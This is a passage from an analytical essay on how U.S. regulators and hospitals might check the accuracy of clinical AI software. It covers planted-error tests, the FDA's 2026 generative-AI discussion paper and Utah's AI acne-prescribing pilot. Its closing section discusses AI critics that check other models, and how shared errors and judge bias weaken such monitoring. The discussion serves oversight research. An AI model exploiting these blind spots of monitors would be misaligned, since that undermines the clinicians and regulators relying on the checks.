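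A stricter criterion would require the developer to run a planted-error test with typical users before claiming the exemption. The test would have to use the number of recommendations and the review time the developer expects in practice. The developer would publish the detection and wrongful override rates, and repeat the test after any update that could change them. Covington notes that developers already struggle to make complex or adaptive algorithms both transparent and usable. An algorithm that keeps changing would be particularly hard to test this way, because earlier results may no longer apply.

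The FDA could recommend such a test without new legislation, since the statute concerns software meant to "enable" a review, and a test with typical users is good evidence of whether the software does that. Making the test compulsory, or making a product's legal status depend on how each hospital uses it, would probably take an act of Congress. It therefore makes sense for the developer to test whether its design lets competent doctors catch errors, and for the hospital to test whether its own doctors catch them with their actual workload.

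The developer would pay for the first test and presumably pass the cost on to hospitals. The test need not be enormous. The trauma experiment assigned three wrong recommendations to each of 34 clinicians, and the intensive-care simulation took about 38 hours of physicians' time. Writing realistic cases and paying experts to judge the answers would add to the cost. A company with hundreds of customers could easily afford this, but two doctors who wrote a useful program for their own hospital might give up. The second test would take up hospital staff time, which hospitals could reduce by sharing planted cases.

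The main objection is that a stricter criterion would burden simple tools. The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include a reminder that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test, an alert about a duplicate order, and a warning that a patient's potassium is low when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. Planting 60 errors in each would waste time. Even a slightly inconvenient requirement could lead developers to withdraw warnings that prevent harm.

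The objection is right about these tools but doesn't justify dropping the test for everything else. A developer could skip the test if the recommendation follows from a published rule and the screen shows the rule and the patient's values. The developer can check such software by running thousands of cases and comparing the output with the rule, so less depends on the doctor. A ranking of treatments, a diagnosis or a prediction from a learned model would still need the test, as would an interaction checker that uses machine learning to decide which warnings to hide. Developers would have an incentive to describe their products as simple, but it is much easier for an outsider to check whether a published rule produces the output than whether the developer intended doctors to rely on that output.

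The FDA is unlikely to adopt this soon. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January revision as part of a move towards a more hands-off approach. In the meantime, hospitals can ask for planted-error results in their contracts. A product that failed a stricter criterion could still stay on the market, but it would count as a device, and the FDA would have to judge how well the software itself performs.

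## Relying on tested performance instead of reviewed reasons

Evidence of how well the software performs could replace the doctor's review, rather than just supplement it. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how the drugs work, because trials show that they help. If software has an equally good record, perhaps a doctor can reasonably follow its recommendation without reviewing the reasons for it.

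### The argument from unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that explaining how a system gets its results can matter less than verifying that they are accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that patients got better justified these prescriptions. In some fields, practitioners can explain from established principles why their methods work, but London argues that medical knowledge of causes is usually too incomplete for that.

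A good explanation can also mislead doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats predict sudden death and these drugs suppress them. A careful doctor who reviewed this reasoning would have approved the prescription. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

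London's argument applies only to the task the software was tested on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. They were less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The model could therefore predict deaths accurately and still be a terrible guide to who could safely go home. The apixaban model with 200 variables could have a similar fault. If doctors gave the lower dose mostly to frail patients, who have more strokes anyway, the model may treat the lower dose as a cause of strokes. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the model's dose or the label's dose would reveal this error, but testing the model on more old records would not.

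Even if London is right, his argument does not help a developer satisfy the independent-review criterion. A doctor who follows an opaque model because of its trial results is relying primarily on the software, even if doing so is sensible. The comparison with drugs also counts against the exemption, because the FDA had to examine apixaban's trials before its maker could sell it, while exempt software can be sold without that examination.

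### Where software differs from a drug

An apixaban tablet sold today contains the same compound as the tablets in the original trials, but software can change with every update. A product built on another company's language model can change without its developer doing anything. Even fixed software may perform differently when it moves to another hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals were using. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

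Repeated local testing would largely answer this objection to old or distant evidence. A harder objection is that a good average does not show that the software is right about a particular patient. Suppose a developer tests a dosing model on 2,000 patients and finds it right for 95% of them. Twenty of the patients were on dialysis, and the model was right for 12 of those. A doctor who trusts the 95% figure for a dialysis patient is making a mistake, but 20 patients are too few to establish the right figure, which could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

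Drug trials have the same weakness, since they report average benefits and some patients in every trial get none. But doctors usually know which characteristics make a drug riskier, and they can watch how the patient responds. A model's errors can depend on things that have no medical meaning, such as the wording of a note. A model also gives different advice to each patient, so testing one is more like testing a doctor who prescribes many drugs than testing a single drug.

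A doctor who relies on the software's tested performance can still check that the inputs are right, that the developer tested the software on patients like this one, and that nothing visible in the room contradicts the output, even if the model is opaque. These checks are much less than the statute seems to require, but they cover the errors that a doctor is best placed to catch.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the software

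The case for relying on tested performance is stronger when the software is more accurate than the doctor. The best-known evidence is a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and the other half could use only the reference sources. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

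The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). But a researcher had written the prompt for GPT-4 working alone with some care, and the physicians had no training in using it. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, told the *New York Times* that many of them had treated it like a search engine and that only a fraction realised they could paste in the whole case.

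GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest. Later studies found that doctors do benefit from AI, but in several of them the AI still did better alone:

| Study and measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025), right diagnosis among ten suggestions | 34% | 52% | 59% |
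| The 2026 skin-disease study with citations, right answers | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The middle row comes from *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, in which 20 clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases. In the simulated consultations in Madrid, the assistant's main suggestion was right in 64% of those where doctors could see it, but the doctors' own first diagnosis was right in 56%.

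AI alone does not always outperform people working with AI. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 92 physicians deciding how to treat patients. Physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, and 6.5 points better than physicians without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

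Some comparisons are unfair to doctors. In Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), an AI system diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of very hard published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians could not look anything up or ask a colleague, which they would do in practice. Nearly all these studies also use cases that someone has already written up, so the AI never has to notice that a patient looks grey or ask whether a headache came on suddenly.

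Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, their errors are independent, and each case has two possible answers. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The software is right and the doctor wrong in 19% of all cases (0.95 × 0.20), and the doctor is right and the software wrong in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). So when they disagree, the software is right about 83% of the time. A doctor who always insists on their own answer raises the error rate from 5% to 20%.

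The best policy for this doctor is to defer to the software unless they have information it lacks, such as a recent weight measurement or a swollen calf, that could justify an exception. This policy is close to what the statute forbids the developer to intend, but it also protects the patient if the software is good enough.

It may make more sense to swap the roles, so that the doctor decides and the software checks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a study of this arrangement across nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model processed the clinician's notes in the background and raised a warning only if it detected a likely mistake. Physicians who later rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped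 to run the study. With this design, clinicians form their first judgment on their own and don't have to audit a better diagnostician, but mistakes that both they and the model miss go uncorrected.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

If doctors cannot reliably check software that is better than they are, somebody has to test the software itself. In a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, the FDA described how it might do this for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content. The agency said its approach was inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) had already reported on a medical journal article that went further and suggested licensing AI much as states license clinicians.

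The paper grades each function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. This ranges from functions that give information without pushing the user towards any action, through functions that direct an action and functions that act under a clinician's supervision, to functions that act entirely alone. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a lawyers' blog post, compares this grading with the usual assessment of device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A wrong output is more likely to do damage when there is less oversight.

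*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, gives the agency's examples of how risk varies by use. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only supplies words. A system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own ranks as lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

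The paper treats a cardiovascular risk score as information rather than an instruction, whereas the agency's 2022 guidance on decision support treated risk scores as too specific to count as mere support. The new view seems more sensible, since a doctor given a number such as 12% still has to decide what to do.

A device's position on the two axes would determine how much testing it needs. The first stage is *benchmarking*, in which the developer runs the finished product, not just the underlying language model, through a large number of test cases. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including whether the software recognises an emergency, stays within its intended use when a user pushes it to go further, indicates uncertainty when appropriate, gives correct doses for patients with poor kidney function, and detects implausible values. Testers can also look for automation bias.

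The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, brings the software closer to real care. The paper describes five methods, roughly in order of rigour:

1. The developer runs the software on records of past patients.
2. The software runs alongside real care, but clinicians do not see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to it.
4. Clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients forward in time, sometimes in a randomised trial.

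These methods would catch different faults. Testing on past records would not reveal that a chatbot fails to ask how a headache began, because a doctor has already asked and written down the answer. Testing with an actor who withholds that fact until asked would reveal the fault. Running the software in the background gives a clean measure of its accuracy, but it cannot show what happens when a busy doctor sees a wrong answer. Only studies in which clinicians use the output can show that, and the FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

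Many questions about health have no single right answer, so testers need a standard to compare the software with. According to Innolitics, the FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". A device that only just meets the second standard is more accurate than about half of the clinicians who might supervise it.

The last stage is monitoring after sale. The developer could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. This would partly answer the objection that software changes over time. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks how a manufacturer can detect and respond to a supplier's changes to the underlying model, for example through contracts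 or technical controls.

The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which stands to gain from an easier path to market, strongly supports it. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the product in one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Both points are true, but monitoring finds those failures only after they have reached patients, and only if somebody notices them. Lenz doubts that the agency will make the trade, because it has offered something similar for other devices and been reluctant to follow through.

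None of this is policy. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that accompanies the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance came years later.

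The paper also covers only devices and does not define which generative AI functions count as devices, a gap that Covington considers critically important for many developers. Software that qualifies for the decision-support exemption would not face any of these tests, so an opaque product with good documentation could still reach doctors without anyone outside the company measuring its error rate.

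### What the comments asked for

Patients, providers and device companies commented on the paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). RAPS found a wide variety of advice in the more than 500 comments.

Vaidya reported that provider groups wanted developers to answer for how their products perform. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also called for manufacturer accountability. It asked for joint federal and state "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules, and for change plans that the FDA approves in advance, which let developers make certain updates without a new review (Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

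The U.S. Chamber of Commerce liked the two axes but wanted them only to guide how much evidence a developer needs, not to become in effect a new device classification. It also opposed treating software for patients as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that collects points to raise at the next appointment is quite different from one that tells a patient to change a dose today. According to Innolitics, the FDA is cautious about software for patients because they cannot check the output. The agency is again counting on a professional's review to lower the risk, without asking how many errors the professional catches.

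The Chamber's most interesting objection is to the idea of "competency". It wants developers to test the specific tasks a device will perform and report where it is unreliable, instead of certifying general ability. This seems right. A licensing exam can sample a small part of medicine because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. A doctor who manages ten difficult cases of kidney failure will almost certainly notice that a recorded weight of 700 kg is a typing error, but a model that does equally well on those cases might not. Still, nobody can write a separate test for every question a general-purpose chatbot might receive, so some sampling is unavoidable for such products.

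Industry is also divided about monitoring. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, opposed universal monitoring requirements for AI devices in its response to an earlier, separate FDA request, saying "there is no one-size-fits all approach" (MedTech Dive). Innolitics would welcome more monitoring if it meant less work before sale. These positions are compatible if AdvaMed's members mainly fear having to do both the monitoring and the work before sale.

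Regulatory uncertainty gives companies a reason to avoid FDA oversight. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that some companies have accepted FDA regulation, but many are waiting for the agency to say what evidence it needs, because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig" (MedTech Dive). More demanding tests for devices would give companies even more reason to avoid regulation unless the conditions for exemption also became harder to meet.

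### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has tried loosening human review of AI prescriptions in steps. It first allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. These renewals repeat a choice that a clinician once made. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI system from a different company, Nolla Health, issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on the skin.

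For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The decision-support exemption probably doesn't cover this, since the software eventually prescribes to patients instead of advising a professional. The pilot applies the rival view, because the software's record gradually replaces a doctor's judgment in each case.

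If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3%. After 500 without one, it is probably below 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effect is dry skin, but it would not be acceptable for blood thinners, where six serious errors in 1,000 prescriptions could mean several strokes or bleeds. Acne is a good place to start because a mistake is usually mild and visible, and the patient can stop using the cream.

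Both limits assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only 30%, finding none in 100 prescriptions is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%. The early stage is therefore much more informative if somebody also plants errors to measure how many the physicians notice. Otherwise, inattentive physicians will make the software look ready for less review.

The weekly samples have to be large enough to catch errors, too. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, one in 200 is wrong, and a physician checks 50 at random. The physician has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one wrong prescription in one week, and about a 63% chance over four weeks. By then the AI has written roughly 20 wrong prescriptions. The physician would do better to check more prescriptions for unusual patients, such as those who take several other medicines or whose answers contradict each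 other, while keeping a small random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

Rules that relax review as evidence accumulates should also allow it to be tightened. A new version of the model, a longer list of drugs or a different group of patients makes some of the earlier performance record irrelevant. Sensible rules would then return the software to an earlier stage of review, as a hospital supervises an experienced surgeon who is learning a new operation.

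### Software that checks software

A second AI system could take over some of the checking from people. It might point out possible mistakes in a recommendation to the doctor, or grade thousands of outputs for a regulator. According to Innolitics, the FDA paper would hold an AI grader to the same standard of independence as a human expert, and it raises the question of whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

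Most of the research comes from outside medicine. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries. People who read its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who did not. The model could sometimes recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, which is of little use to a reviewer who needs an explanation to check.

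In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained an AI critic to find errors in computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had just found it. Trained on these examples, the critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms, so human review improved the results in this case.

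Code is unusually easy to check because a reader who learns where a bug might be can run the program to test for it. If an AI critic flags that an apixaban dose ignores the patient's weight, the doctor can check this against the drug label almost as quickly. An objection that a readmission risk of 23% looks too high is harder to check, because the reasoning behind both the estimate and the objection is opaque to the doctor.

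Shared errors are the main limit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

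Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations to a doctor, of which 50 are wrong, and that a second AI flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It catches 40 errors and raises about 48 false alarms. Ten errors remain among the 912 recommendations it did not flag, or about 1.1%. Now suppose that 30 of the 50 errors come from something both systems learned, such as a dose that was standard until last year, and that the second system catches only 10% of those but still catches 80% of the rest. It catches 19 errors, and 31 remain among the unflagged recommendations, or 3.3%. A developer who tested the checker only on invented mistakes might measure the 80% and never discover that the rate is lower for shared errors. The doctor would see the answer labeled as checked by a second system and would have less reason to check it.

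Using another company's model as the checker is of limited help, because models trained on similar data make similar errors. A different method or a different source of information should help more. For example, an ordinary program that compares the dose with the current drug label does not depend on what either model learned in training, which may be out of date. But such a program can check only what someone can write down as a rule, so it would leave most diagnoses unchecked. Like the pharmacist who worked from the same record as the software, it would also miss a mistyped weight.
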